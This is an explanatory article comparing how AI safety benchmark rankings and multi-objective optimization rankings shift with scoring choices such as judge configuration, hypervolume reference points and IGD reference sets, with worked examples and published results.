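# Whether AI safety rankings reverse when the metric changes, compared with hypervolume and IGD in multi-objective optimization

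## How optimization algorithms and AI models come to be ranked

A safety benchmark is a standardized test that scores an AI model on how often it responds in a harmful way. Developers cite these scores when they release a model, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and regulators increasingly build them into risk assessments, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026). The scores make it easy to rank one model as safer than another, but the ranking may change if the scoring does. Researchers in multi-objective optimization have faced this problem for longer.

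Researchers in evolutionary multi-objective optimization (EMO) have learned that which search algorithm ranks first can depend on the formula they use to score the results. *Difficulties in Fair Performance Comparison of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2022) showed that the outcome also depends on the formula's settings, the test problems and when the search stops. Several experiments from 2026 make it possible to ask whether AI safety rankings behave the same way.

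### Why a set of solutions needs a number

An objective is a quantity to be minimized or maximized. Many real problems have several conflicting objectives. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the example of a new drug, which should be potent, cheap to synthesize and low in side effects.

Suppose an engineer has four designs for a machine and scores each for cost and for emissions, where lower is better on both:

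| Design | Cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 4 |
| R | 8 | 2 |
| S | 5 | 6 |

Design Q costs less and pollutes less than S, so nobody who cares only about cost and pollution has a reason to build S. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so Q dominates S. P, Q and R are non-dominated because, in any pair of them, each design is better on one objective and worse on the other. The Pareto front consists of the objective values of all feasible solutions that no other feasible solution dominates. If no further designs are feasible, these are the objective values of P, Q and R.

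Dominance cannot settle the choice among P, Q and R, which requires a preference, such as how much extra cost is acceptable to avoid a unit of emissions. A user who can state the preference in advance can combine both objectives into one and search for a single best design. Emmerich and Deutz contrast this with an approach in which the user sees the available trade-offs before choosing. EMO algorithms are mostly used for this second approach. They start from a population of candidate solutions, create new candidates by recombining and mutating old ones, keep the better ones and repeat, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The user receives a set of solutions, ideally spread along the Pareto front.

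This makes it hard to decide which algorithm did better. Emmerich and Deutz define one set of non-dominated solutions as better than another if the two sets differ and, for each solution in the worse set, the better set contains one that is at least as good on every objective. If one algorithm returns {P, R} and another returns {Q}, neither set is better than the other. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) describes the sets that algorithms produce as typically incomparable by dominance, and *Multi-Objective Archiving* (2023) treats dominance between sets as generally too weak to tell them apart.

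Researchers get around this with a quality indicator, a function that turns a set of solutions into one number. Any two sets can then be ranked or tied, even when neither dominates the other. The result depends on what the indicator rewards. Li, Chen and Yao list four qualities that an indicator may reward: closeness to the Pareto front, the extent of the region covered, evenness of spacing, and the number of distinct non-dominated solutions. An indicator that counts solutions ranks {P, R} above {Q}, because {P, R} has two solutions and {Q} has one. An indicator that looks for the lowest sum of cost and emissions ranks {Q} above {P, R}, because the lowest sum is 8 in {Q} and 10 in {P, R}.

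The two usual indicators are hypervolume, the volume of objective space that a set of solutions dominates up to a chosen reference point, and inverted generational distance (IGD), the average distance from points representing the Pareto front to the nearest solution in the set. Any single indicator discards information about the set, so *A Pareto-metaheuristic for a bi-objective winner determination problem* (2012), a study of procurement auctions, recommends using more than one. Researchers rank algorithms by running each one many times on a test suite, a fixed collection of problems, and averaging the indicator over the runs. Ishibuchi and colleagues used 31 runs per algorithm.

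### From a prompt to a place in the ranking

Producing a model's safety score takes a longer series of steps, each involving a choice that could have been made differently. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that can serve as the running example. The experiment uses HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, and six models available by April 2026, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

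To rank AI models for safety, someone first has to decide which harms the prompts will cover and how many requests to write for each. The HarmBench set in this experiment contains 400 behaviours. Of these, 100 concern copyright, 67 cybercrime, 56 chemical or biological harm and 25 harassment, and the rest fall under illegal activity, misinformation and general harm.

Next the evaluator runs the models and collects their responses. Zhang took one response per behaviour at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation in the text. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used 0.6 with other models and benchmarks. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) list further decisions that the evaluator makes before running the model: the template around the prompt, the number of worked examples shown to the model, its numerical precision, and the method of reading its answer. These settings together form the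 harness, and they found that most benchmark papers do not fully specify them.

Deciding whether a response is harmful then takes judgement, so evaluators usually have another language model label the responses, using a prompt and a rubric. "Judge" here means the model, prompt and rubric together. Zhang's main analysis used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge model and defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

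A judge also needs a threshold, a point at which a response starts to count as unsafe. Benchmarks differ a great deal here, even when they have similar aims. Khan and Hadfield-Menell picked five that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, and ran them with these scorers:

| Benchmark | Judge model | Scale | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | yes/no | any ethical concern |
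| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | degree of compliance that violates policy |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | yes/no | specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | non-refusal, specificity and convincingness |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | yes/no | some level of answer |

On HEx-PHI's five-point scale, scores of 4 and above counted as unsafe. A response that discusses a dangerous subject in general terms could fail HarmEval but pass JailbreakBench.

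The scoring rule, the formula that turns labelled responses into a benchmark score, is most often a simple proportion. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the degrees they use. Even a simple proportion requires deciding which verdicts to count. In Zhang's experiment, the software could not parse 4.6% of the judge's verdicts, and Zhang excluded them.

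Averaging also involves a choice of weights. A mean over HarmBench's 400 behaviours gives copyright four times the weight of harassment because the set contains four times as many copyright requests. A mean of the seven category rates would weight the categories equally. Yu and colleagues argue that HarmBench's single attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial attempts that end in an unsafe response, hides qualitative differences between harms.

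Last, the evaluator sorts the models by score. Sorting discards the size of the gaps, so a lead of a tenth of a point and a lead of thirty points both become a lead of one place. The order also varies. Zhang lists the safest model first, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell give rank 1 to the least safe. There is no settled practice for the ranking process as a whole. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency that closed in March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

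### Measuring disagreement between rankings

The most direct sign of trouble is a strict reversal: model A scores better than B under one admissible choice of metric and worse under another. If a and b are the two models' scores under one choice, and a′ and b′ their scores under the other, a strict reversal occurs when

(a − b)(a′ − b′) < 0.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses this test and leaves out pairs that tie under either choice. If a pair ties under one choice and has a winner under the other, its ranking has changed but not strictly reversed.

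To measure how often the ranking of A and B reverses across the admissible configurations, Li and colleagues count the configurations in which A leads, those in which B leads and those in which they tie. The flip rate is the smaller of the A and B counts divided by the total number of configurations. If A leads in 30 of 48 configurations, B leads in 12 and they tie in 6, the flip rate is 12/48, or 25%. It can never exceed 50%. A flip rate of zero means that no strict reversal occurred in the configurations tried, though some may be ties.

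These definitions depend heavily on the word "admissible", because a perverse enough metric can reverse almost any ranking. Li and colleagues admitted a setting only if they could trace it to a benchmark, a standard evaluation package or published work on evaluation practice, and they fixed the list before they saw results.

Whole rankings call for a summary of agreement. Kendall's tau works through every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Without ties,

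tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

If one scoring rule ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, the rankings disagree on two of the ten pairs (A and B, D and E) and agree on the other eight. Kendall's tau is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give +1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

Spearman's rho instead measures how far each item moves between the two rankings. For n items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here four models move by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the second ranking were B, C, A, D, E, tau would still be 0.6, but rho would fall to 0.7 because A moves two places and squaring gives longer moves more weight.

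Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankings. It adds up each item's ranks and compares the spread of these totals with the widest possible spread, which occurs when all the rankings are identical. W ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and is 0.9 for the two original rankings above.

None of the three coefficients shows where two rankings disagree. The rankings A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, E, C also have a tau of 0.6, but they agree on the safest model, unlike the rankings in the first example. When Zhang had the same responses judged under 12 differently worded prompts, the average tau between the resulting rankings was 0.89. For six models, which form 15 pairs, that corresponds to slightly less than one swapped pair per comparison of two rankings, on average. Even when tau is this high, a swap can matter to someone choosing between the two models involved.

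### Three causes of disagreement

Two rankings can differ for reasons that have very different consequences, and a reversal alone is not enough to identify the reason.

Rescoring is the cleanest case because the models' outputs stay fixed and only the scoring changes. Zhang's 12 judge prompts are one example. Khan and Hadfield-Menell provide another, having generated each response once and passed it to all five scorers. Differences between scorers on the same prompts therefore cannot come from the models having answered differently. Rescoring is also closest to the machine designs above, where two indicators disagreed about the same sets.

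Sometimes the two rankings measure different things. XSTest, a benchmark of exaggerated refusal, and HarmBench can rank two models in opposite orders without contradiction, because a model may be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at answering harmless ones. The difference can be much harder to notice when the questions are the same. Li and colleagues scored some benchmarks in two ways, by extracting a label from the model's written answer and by computing which of the fixed answer options the model assigned the highest probability. Because these methods measure different things, Li and colleagues recalculated their flip rates within each method to avoid mistaking this difference for an unstable ranking.

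Rescoring the same outputs is not always clearly distinct from measuring a different property. The ForbiddenQuestions and JailbreakBench scorers can label the same response, but the first checks for any kind of answer and the second for specific harmful details, so they arguably measure different properties. When the outputs are fixed, though, the difference in results must come from the scorer, not from changes in the model's behaviour between runs.

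The remaining cause is a sample that is too small. A benchmark contains only some of the prompts its makers could have written, and a different set would have produced somewhat different scores. Suppose two models each answer 400 prompts and about 10% of each model's responses are harmful. The standard error of each rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points if the two sets of results are independent. A two-point lead could therefore easily disappear or reverse with new prompts, even under the same metric.

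Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report scores without confidence intervals, so readers often cannot tell whether a lead is of this kind. Several methods can help. Zhang redrew the 400 behaviours 1,000 times with replacement to see how much the results moved. This procedure, called the bootstrap, cannot capture variation from new responses or a less consistent judge. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* compares a deliberately chosen subset of questions with 1,000 random subsets of matching size and composition, and looks for reversals beyond those that random selection produces. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three general benchmarks using a statistical model that separates sources of variation. In many cases, this gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques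 do.

### The proposed correspondence

Three parts of multi-objective optimization have counterparts in AI safety evaluation. A quality indicator corresponds to a scoring rule, since each reduces many results to one number. The hypervolume's reference point corresponds to the judge and its threshold. Each is a setting that affects how much a given result counts but does not appear in the final score. A test suite corresponds to a benchmark, since each is the set of cases on which all the algorithms or models are compared.

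This hypothesis can be tested against data. If model A has a lower rate of harmful responses than model B in every category, A ranks ahead on every weighted average with positive weights. Reversals should therefore occur only when each model has the lower rate in at least one category. Hypervolume offers a similar protection in multi-objective optimization because, unlike IGD, it is Pareto compliant. It always gives a strictly better value to a set that is better by dominance, as long as the reference point is not too close to the front.

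The pairing of reference point and judge looks weaker than the other two, because moving a reference point leaves every solution's objective values unchanged, while a new judge relabels the responses and so changes the category rates themselves. A model that led in every category may no longer do so under the new judge. Optimization also compares sets of solutions, whereas AI safety rankings usually compare single models. Finally, no one knows the Pareto front of AI safety, and distance-based indicators such as IGD need the true front or a suitable approximation of it, as *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) explains.

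## How hypervolume and IGD choose different winners

Hypervolume and IGD can disagree about which set of solutions is better, even when the sets lie on the Pareto front. Each indicator gives its best value to a different arrangement of solutions, and that arrangement can change with the indicator's settings. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues note in *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* that researchers who compare EMO algorithms tend to assume that a set spread evenly over the whole front is good and that both indicators will score it highly. An example with three solutions per set is small enough to work out by hand.

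### The three formulas

Suppose a problem has m objectives, all to be minimized, and an algorithm returns a set S. Each solution s in S has objective values s₁, …, sₘ and dominates a box that stretches from s to the reference point r = (r₁, …, rₘ). The hypervolume is the volume that these boxes cover together, counting any overlap once:

HV(S) = volume of the union, over all s in S, of [s₁, r₁] × … × [sₘ, rₘ].

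With two objectives the boxes are rectangles and the hypervolume is an area. A larger value is better.

IGD averages distances from a reference set Z, usually a large number of points spaced evenly over the Pareto front:

IGD(S) = (1/|Z|) × Σ over z in Z of the smallest d(z, s), where d(z, s) = √(Σ (sᵢ − zᵢ)²).

Here |Z| is the number of points in the reference set, and a smaller IGD is better. A set scores well if every part of the front is close to one of its solutions.

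IGD+ is a variant that Ishibuchi, Masuda and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Modified Distance Calculation in Generational Distance and Inverted Generational Distance*. It keeps the averaging and changes only the distance:

d⁺(z, s) = √(Σ max(sᵢ − zᵢ, 0)²).

In IGD+, an objective adds to the distance between a solution and a reference point z only if the solution is worse than z on that objective. If a solution is 3 units worse than z on cost and 4 units better on emissions, its distance from z is 5 under IGD and 3 under IGD+.

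### Two sets on a straight front

Take a problem with two objectives whose Pareto front is the straight line f₁ + f₂ = 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two algorithms return these sets:

A = {(0, 1), (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0)}

B = {(1/6, 5/6), (1/2, 1/2), (5/6, 1/6)}

Set A includes both ends of the front, while the outer solutions of B lie a sixth of the way in from the ends. Every solution is on the front, so none dominates another and dominance cannot rank the sets.

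To find the hypervolume of A with a reference point at (r, r), cut the dominated area into vertical strips. Between f₁ = 0 and f₁ = 1/2 the strip has height r − 1. Between 1/2 and 1 it has height r − 1/2, and from 1 to r it has height r. Adding the strips, and doing the same for B, gives

HV(A) = (r − 1)/2 + (r − 1/2)/2 + r(r − 1) = r² − 3/4

HV(B) = (r − 5/6)/3 + (r − 1/2)/3 + (r − 1/6)(r − 5/6) = r² − r/3 − 11/36.

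The difference HV(A) − HV(B) is r/3 − 4/9, so A wins only if r is greater than 4/3.

Suppose the IGD reference set is dense and evenly spaced along the front, which is √2 long. For A, the average distance from a point on the front to the nearest solution is an eighth of that length, so IGD(A) = √2/8, or about 0.177. B divides the front into three equal stretches with a solution in the middle of each, which reduces the average distance to a twelfth of the length, or about 0.118. IGD does not use the reference point r, so B wins whatever r is.

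| Indicator and setting | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, r = 1.1 | 0.460 | 0.538 | B |
| Hypervolume, r = 2 | 3.250 | 3.028 | A |
| IGD, dense reference set | 0.177 | 0.118 | B |
| IGD+, dense reference set | 0.125 | 0.083 | B |

A study that used r = 1.1 would find that hypervolume and IGD agree, while one that used r = 2 would find that they disagree about the same solutions. Replacing IGD with IGD+ does not remove the disagreement, because moving a solution along this front worsens one objective by exactly as much as it improves the other. IGD+ therefore always equals IGD divided by √2 and ranks the sets in the same order.

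The reference point has this effect because it controls how much the ends of the front count. In set A, the end solution (1, 0) alone dominates a rectangle 1/2 high and r − 1 wide, whose area is 0.05 at r = 1.1, 0.5 at r = 2 and 4.5 at r = 10. The area that only the middle solution dominates stays at 1/4. Moving the reference point outwards therefore works like raising the weight on the end solutions.

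### Each indicator has its own best arrangement

A and B are not arbitrary sets. Keep the middle solution at (1/2, 1/2) and place the other two at (x, 1 − x) and (1 − x, x), where x is how far they lie from the ends. A has x = 0 and B has x = 1/6. The indicators become

HV = r² − 3/4 + (3 − 2r)x − 2x²

IGD = √2 × (x² + (1/2 − x)²/2).

When r is 1.5 or more, any move inwards lowers the hypervolume, so A is best under hypervolume. When r is between 1 and 1.5, hypervolume is largest at x = (3 − 2r)/4. This is 0.2 at r = 1.1, slightly further in than B, and 1/6 at r = 7/6, where B is best under both indicators. IGD is smallest at x = 1/6 whatever r is. A solution at the very end of the front has reference-set points on one side only, so moving it slightly inwards lowers IGD by bringing it closer to more points than it moves away from.

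An indicator's optimal distribution is the arrangement of a given number of solutions that gives the indicator its best value. *Theory of the hypervolume indicator* (2009) is an early mathematical study of hypervolume's optimal distributions and how they depend on the reference point. For n solutions on the straight front above, hypervolume's optimal distribution is evenly spaced and includes both ends if and only if r is at least 1 + 1/(n − 1), as Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reference Point Specification in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Comparison and Efficient Search*. IGD's optimal distribution is also evenly spaced, but with a dense reference set it runs only from 1/(2n) to 1 − 1/(2n), so it never includes the ends.

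With two objectives, this margin is only 0.005 for a set of 100 solutions. Leaving out the boundary matters more with more objectives, because the front then has edges and faces instead of two end points, and they hold many more of the solutions. If 66 solutions cover a triangular front evenly, 30 of them lie on its edges. In a five-objective example by Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues, 875 of 1,001 evenly spread solutions are on the boundary. According to the 2022 paper by Ishibuchi and colleagues, IGD's optimal distribution leaves out boundary solutions here too, so it places a large share of the solutions differently from an even spread over the whole front.

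The two indicators differ more on curved fronts, where only IGD's optimal distribution stays close to even. When Ishibuchi and colleagues searched for the best nine solutions on two curved fronts, using r = 2, the best sets for hypervolume had more solutions around the centre than near the ends. On one front, the best set omitted both ends even though the reference point was far away.

### How agreement varies with the shape of the front

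In *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020) compared how nine indicators rank solution sets on problems with three objectives. For each indicator, they ran a search algorithm 31 times, looking for the solutions on the front that gave the best value, and kept the best result. For each of six front shapes, this produced nine sets of 21 solutions, one per indicator. They added a tenth set, spaced evenly on a grid, and ranked all ten with every indicator. They used r = 1.2 for hypervolume and a reference set of 1,035 points for IGD.

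On a concave front, one that bulges away from the point that would be best on every objective, IGD's optimal set ranked last of the ten sets under hypervolume, and hypervolume's optimal set ranked ninth under IGD. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.60, meaning they disagreed on the order of 36 of the 45 pairs of sets. The evenly spaced set, which looks like the natural ideal, ranked sixth under hypervolume and third under IGD.

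The other five shapes are in the supplement, *A Supplementary File for "An Analysis of Quality Indicators"* (2020). A convex front bends towards the best point. Each corner of an ordinary triangular front has the worst value on one objective and the best on the other two, while an inverted triangular front swaps best and worst.

| Shape of front | Tau, hypervolume and IGD | Tau, hypervolume and IGD+ |
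|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Concave | −0.60 | 0.82 |
| Convex | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Inverted linear | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Inverted concave | −0.64 | −0.07 |
| Inverted convex | −0.20 | 0.91 |

Hypervolume and IGD tend to give conflicting rankings on five of the six front shapes and nearly unrelated rankings on the sixth. IGD+ rankings follow hypervolume's closely on two shapes and not at all on the other four. The optimal distributions for IGD+ resemble those for hypervolume on most fronts, but two indicators can rate similar sets highest and still rank the remaining sets differently.

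These coefficients probably overstate the disagreement in ordinary use. Nine of the ten sets are extreme cases, each tailored to one indicator. Real algorithms may produce sets that are more alike or that differ in how close they come to the front. Tanabe and Ishibuchi repeated the ranking with five and eight objectives, and most, but not all, of their results held.

*Consistencies and Contradictions of Performance Metrics in Multiobjective Optimization*, an earlier study by Jiang, Ong and colleagues, appears to contradict the result for convex fronts. They found that IGD agreed with hypervolume on convex fronts and conflicted with it on some concave ones. They used two-objective fronts of the form f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ = 1, which are convex when p is below 1 and concave when it is above 1. On each front, they compared a set built from evenly spaced weights with a set designed for large hypervolume.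 The second set had higher hypervolume on every curved front. It also had better IGD until p reached about 1.5, and worse IGD from there up to 3, the highest value they tried.

Differences between the two studies could easily account for this. Jiang and colleagues compared one pair of sets per front, while Tanabe and Ishibuchi compared 45. Jiang and colleagues also put the reference point at the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective found on the front. With the reference point there, the ends of the front add nothing to the hypervolume, and they add little to IGD either. The indicators also agree in the three-solution example when r is close to 1. A finding that two indicators agree on a certain shape of front may therefore hold only for the reference point and sets used in that study.

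### When the worse set gets the better score

In all the comparisons so far, every solution was on the front, so a user could reasonably want either set. IGD can also rank a clearly worse set higher. Ishibuchi and colleagues constructed two solution sets for a two-objective problem, with each solution in one set dominated by a solution in the other. With 13 evenly spaced points in the reference set, the dominated set had the better IGD, at 0.2958 compared with 0.3032 for the dominating set (smaller is better).

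No preference between the objectives could justify this result, because for every solution in the winning set, the losing set contains one that dominates it. Hypervolume is Pareto compliant, so it ranks these two sets correctly for any reference point that is not too close to the front. IGD is not Pareto compliant, but it can still rank sets correctly. When Ishibuchi and colleagues moved the 13 points to the positions that maximize hypervolume, IGD was 0.2886 for the dominated set and 0.2841 for the other, which is the right order.

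A smaller example from the 2015 paper by Ishibuchi and colleagues shows the cause clearly. The reference set is {(1, 0), (0, 10)}, and the two solution sets contain one solution each, (2, 5) and (2, 1). The solution (2, 1) dominates (2, 5) because they are equal on the first objective and (2, 1) is better on the second.

| Solution | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 10) | IGD | IGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
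| (2, 5) | 5.10 | 5.39 | 5.24 | 3.55 |
| (2, 1) | 1.41 | 9.22 | 5.32 | 1.71 |

Improving the second objective from 5 to 1 moves the solution closer to (1, 0) but further from (0, 10), which has a very poor value on that objective. IGD penalizes the extra distance, even though it comes entirely from the improvement. IGD+ excludes it. Both solutions are 2 units worse than (0, 10) on the first objective and better on the second, so both have an IGD+ distance of 2 from that point, and (2, 1) wins because it is closer to (1, 0).

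IGD+ only partly fixes this fault. It is weakly Pareto compliant, meaning that a better set never gets a worse value but may get the same value. Suppose the reference set contains only the two ends of the straight front, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Set A has an IGD+ of 0, and so does A without its middle solution, (1/2, 1/2). The full set is better by dominance because nothing in the smaller set is as good as (1/2, 1/2) on both objectives. The full set also has the higher hypervolume, r² − 3/4 compared with r² − 1.

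Hypervolume loses its strict guarantee if the reference point r is exactly 1. The end solutions of A then contribute no area, so A has a hypervolume of 1/4, the same as the single solution (1/2, 1/2).

In 2022, Ishibuchi and colleagues knew of no Pareto compliant indicator other than hypervolume, though Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues had noted that the standard hypervolume belongs to a wider class of compliant measures that includes weighted versions. Compliance is a good reason to use hypervolume when two algorithms differ in how close they get to the front. It helps much less when both have reached the front, or when there are many objectives, because then one solution set seldom dominates the other. Compliance does not constrain how an indicator ranks A and B.

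### Four winners from one hypervolume formula

Rankings can also reverse under hypervolume alone when the reference point changes. Ishibuchi and colleagues placed four sets of 66 solutions on an inverted triangular front, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 2 with each objective between 0 and 1. They calculated each set's hypervolume with the reference point at (r, r, r), raising r from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01.

| Set of 66 solutions | Values of r at which it wins |
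|---|---|
| Interior of the front only | 1.00 to 1.05 |
| Evenly spread over the whole front | 1.06 to 1.29 |
| 15 in the interior, 51 on the boundary | 1.30 to 6.08 |
| Boundary only | 6.09 to 10.00 |

Each set has the largest hypervolume for some values of r, but the evenly spread set, which Ishibuchi and colleagues judge clearly the best by eye, ranks first only in a narrow range. At r = 1, solutions on the boundary add nothing to the hypervolume. As r grows, they contribute more while the interior solutions contribute the same amount, until a set with no interior solutions ranks first.

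Published studies have used reference points that differ by more than the width of that band. For one common test problem, Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues found studies that placed the reference point at the nadir point itself and at 1%, 10%, 40% and 100% beyond it. Among the four sets above, the interior set would win at r = 1 and 1.01, the even spread at 1.1, and the mostly boundary set at 1.4 and 2. This reversal did not occur in those studies because their test problem has a front of a different shape. But if reference points were chosen the same way for an inverted front, a reader could not tell from a reported hypervolume that the winner depended on that choice.

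### IGD and the number of points in its reference set

IGD has a similar weakness. Ishibuchi and colleagues compared three sets of 78 solutions on an ordinary triangular front. The first is spread evenly over the whole front. The second is inset, with evenly spaced solutions that stay clear of the edges. The third is lopsided: it consists of a grid of 91 evenly spaced points with the bottom row of 13 removed, so it leaves one side of the front uncovered. They calculated IGD with evenly spaced reference sets of many sizes, of which these are a selection:

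| Points in reference set | Even | Inset | Lopsided | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.0415 | 0.0401 | 0.0519 | Inset |
| 78 | 0.0000 | 0.0354 | 0.0509 | Even |
| 91 | 0.0421 | 0.0680 | 0.0168 | Lopsided |
| 105 | 0.0423 | 0.0507 | 0.0496 | Even |
| 190 | 0.0431 | 0.0436 | 0.0474 | Even |
| 210 | 0.0432 | 0.0428 | 0.0472 | Inset |
| 20,100 | 0.0449 | 0.0406 | 0.0451 | Inset |

The results at 78 and 91 points depend on where the reference points happen to fall. The 78-point reference set is identical to the even set, so the even set gets a perfect score of zero. The 91-point reference set contains all 78 solutions of the lopsided set, so only the other 13 reference points add any distance. The inset set does badly here because each of its solutions lies midway between three reference points.

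In the three-solution example, the winner under IGD also depends on the reference set. If the reference set contains only the three points of A, A wins with an IGD of 0 against 0.157 for B. With five evenly spaced reference points, A and B tie at 0.141. With a dense reference set, B wins, as before.

A large reference set removes these accidents, and the winner in the table stays the same from 210 points to 20,100. That winner is the inset set, which most people would not expect. It wins because it resembles IGD's optimal distribution, which avoids the edges. With 20,100 points, the even set and the lopsided set are almost level, at 0.0449 and 0.0451, although the even set covers the whole front and the lopsided set misses one side. Adding reference points makes IGD more precise but does not make it measure coverage of the edges.

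### Why triangular fronts hid the problem

For years researchers had little reason to notice how much the reference point matters, because almost all the problems in DTLZ and WFG, two widely used test suites, have ordinary triangular fronts, where the reference point has little effect. When Ishibuchi and colleagues rotated the front in the four-set comparison to make it an ordinary triangle, the even spread won at every value of r from 1 to 10.

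If two sets both contain all three corners of the triangular front f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 1, hypervolume ranks them in the same order for every reference point (r, r, r) with r of at least 1. The corner (1, 0, 0) is at least as good as every point with f₁ of 1 or more, since no solution can go below 0 on the other two objectives. The other corners do the same for f₂ and f₃, so a set with all three dominates everything outside the unit cube. Its hypervolume is r³ minus the volume inside the cube that it doesn't dominate, which doesn't depend on r.

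On an inverted front, no single solution can do this. Along the edge where f₁ = 1, the other two objectives satisfy f₂ + f₃ = 1, so each solution is better than its neighbours on one of these objectives and worse on the other. As the reference point moves out in the f₁ direction, every solution on that edge gains some volume of its own. Sets with more solutions there gain more, so the ranking of the sets can change.

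Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues calculated how much hypervolume each solution contributes in a set of 1,001 evenly spread solutions with five objectives. At r = 1.1, every solution contributes the same amount on both shapes of front. At r = 1.5, on the ordinary front, each of the five corners contributes 5 times as much as an interior solution, and the contributions of all other solutions stay the same. On the inverted front, each corner contributes 625 times as much as an interior solution, and even the least extreme boundary solutions contribute 5 times as much.

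With only two objectives, the ordinary and inverted fronts are the same line. The ranking of A and B reverses in this case because B doesn't include the ends of the line. HV(A) has the form described above, r² minus a constant, but HV(B) also contains the term −r/3, which lowers it more as the reference point moves away.

In the 2017 paper, Ishibuchi and colleagues took 91 evenly spread solutions on an ordinary triangular front and made 20 more sets by shrinking or stretching the spacing between the solutions. The original set had the largest hypervolume at all three reference points they tried, r = 1.01, 13/12 and 1.5. A researcher who tested reference points only on this kind of problem could conclude that the choice hardly matters.

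### Choosing the settings

The usual guideline is to put the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point, without saying how far. Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues propose a definite rule. After rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 on the front, set

r = 1 + 1/H,

where H is the number of intervals along each side of the front when the solutions form an even grid. With two objectives and n solutions, H is n − 1. For 66 solutions and three objectives H is 10 and r is 1.1, which falls in the band where the even spread won the four-set comparison. For 15 solutions and five objectives H is 2 and r is 1.5. If the number of solutions does not match a complete grid, H comes from the largest grid that does not exceed it.

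The rule rests on a judgement that, for fairness, every solution in an evenly spread set on a linear front should contribute the same volume, so that none has a dominant or negligible effect. The 2017 paper advises a larger r if there is a clear reason to consider the extreme solutions more important. The rule makes studies easier to compare because it replaces an unexplained choice with a stated one, but equal contributions may not be what a particular user needs.

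In 2022, Ishibuchi and colleagues recommended calculating hypervolume with more than one reference point, such as r = 1.2 and r = 2. If the results agree, they seem reliable, and if not, a further indicator is advisable. For IGD, they recommended many evenly spaced points over the entire front, to avoid the coincidences in the table above. They advised using both indicators, since the two have different optimal distributions and are likely to give different results. Calculation time for hypervolume rises steeply with the number of objectives. Where it becomes impractical, they suggested IGD+, which they said has similar optimal distributions to hypervolume. The table of coefficients by front shape is a reason to be cautious about that substitution, at least for sets that have already reached the front.

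They also suggested looking at the solutions. A common method is a parallel coordinate graph, which draws each solution as a line crossing several vertical axes, one for each objective. The graph shows clearly when a set fails to reach the extremes of an objective, but it can be misleading about evenness. When the four sets of 66 solutions are graphed this way, the one with solutions only on the boundary appears the most uniform.

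Following this advice does not always produce a winner. Hypervolume ranks B above A at r = 1.2 but A above B at r = 2, so another indicator is needed. IGD and IGD+ with dense reference sets both rank B first, but these results are not independent evidence, because on this front the two indicators are the same measurement on different scales. Both rank B higher because it stays away from the ends of the front. The rule for r gives 1.5 for three solutions, and at that value hypervolume ranks A first. The choice then depends on whether the user wants to see the cheapest and the cleanest designs available or would prefer options closer to the middle. Ishibuchi and colleagues say that when the decision maker has a preference about solution sets, the choice of indicator should be consistent with it.

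## How test problems and stopping rules change which algorithm wins

The solution sets compared so far were built to show how indicators differ. When researchers compare real algorithms, the winner also depends on which problems they use, when they stop the search and how many solutions each algorithm keeps. Changing the most widely used test problems can affect the ranking more than changing the indicator does.

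### Two test suites and their inverted versions

Most comparisons with more than three objectives use the DTLZ and WFG suites, which contain nine problems each. Researchers can choose the number of objectives, m, in most of these problems. They usually test on the first four DTLZ problems and all nine WFG problems. Ten of these 13 problems have a triangular front. If each objective is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the front of DTLZ1 is a flat triangle, f₁ + … + fₘ = 1, and the fronts of DTLZ2 to DTLZ4 and WFG4 to WFG9 are all the same curved triangle, f₁² + … + fₘ² = 1.

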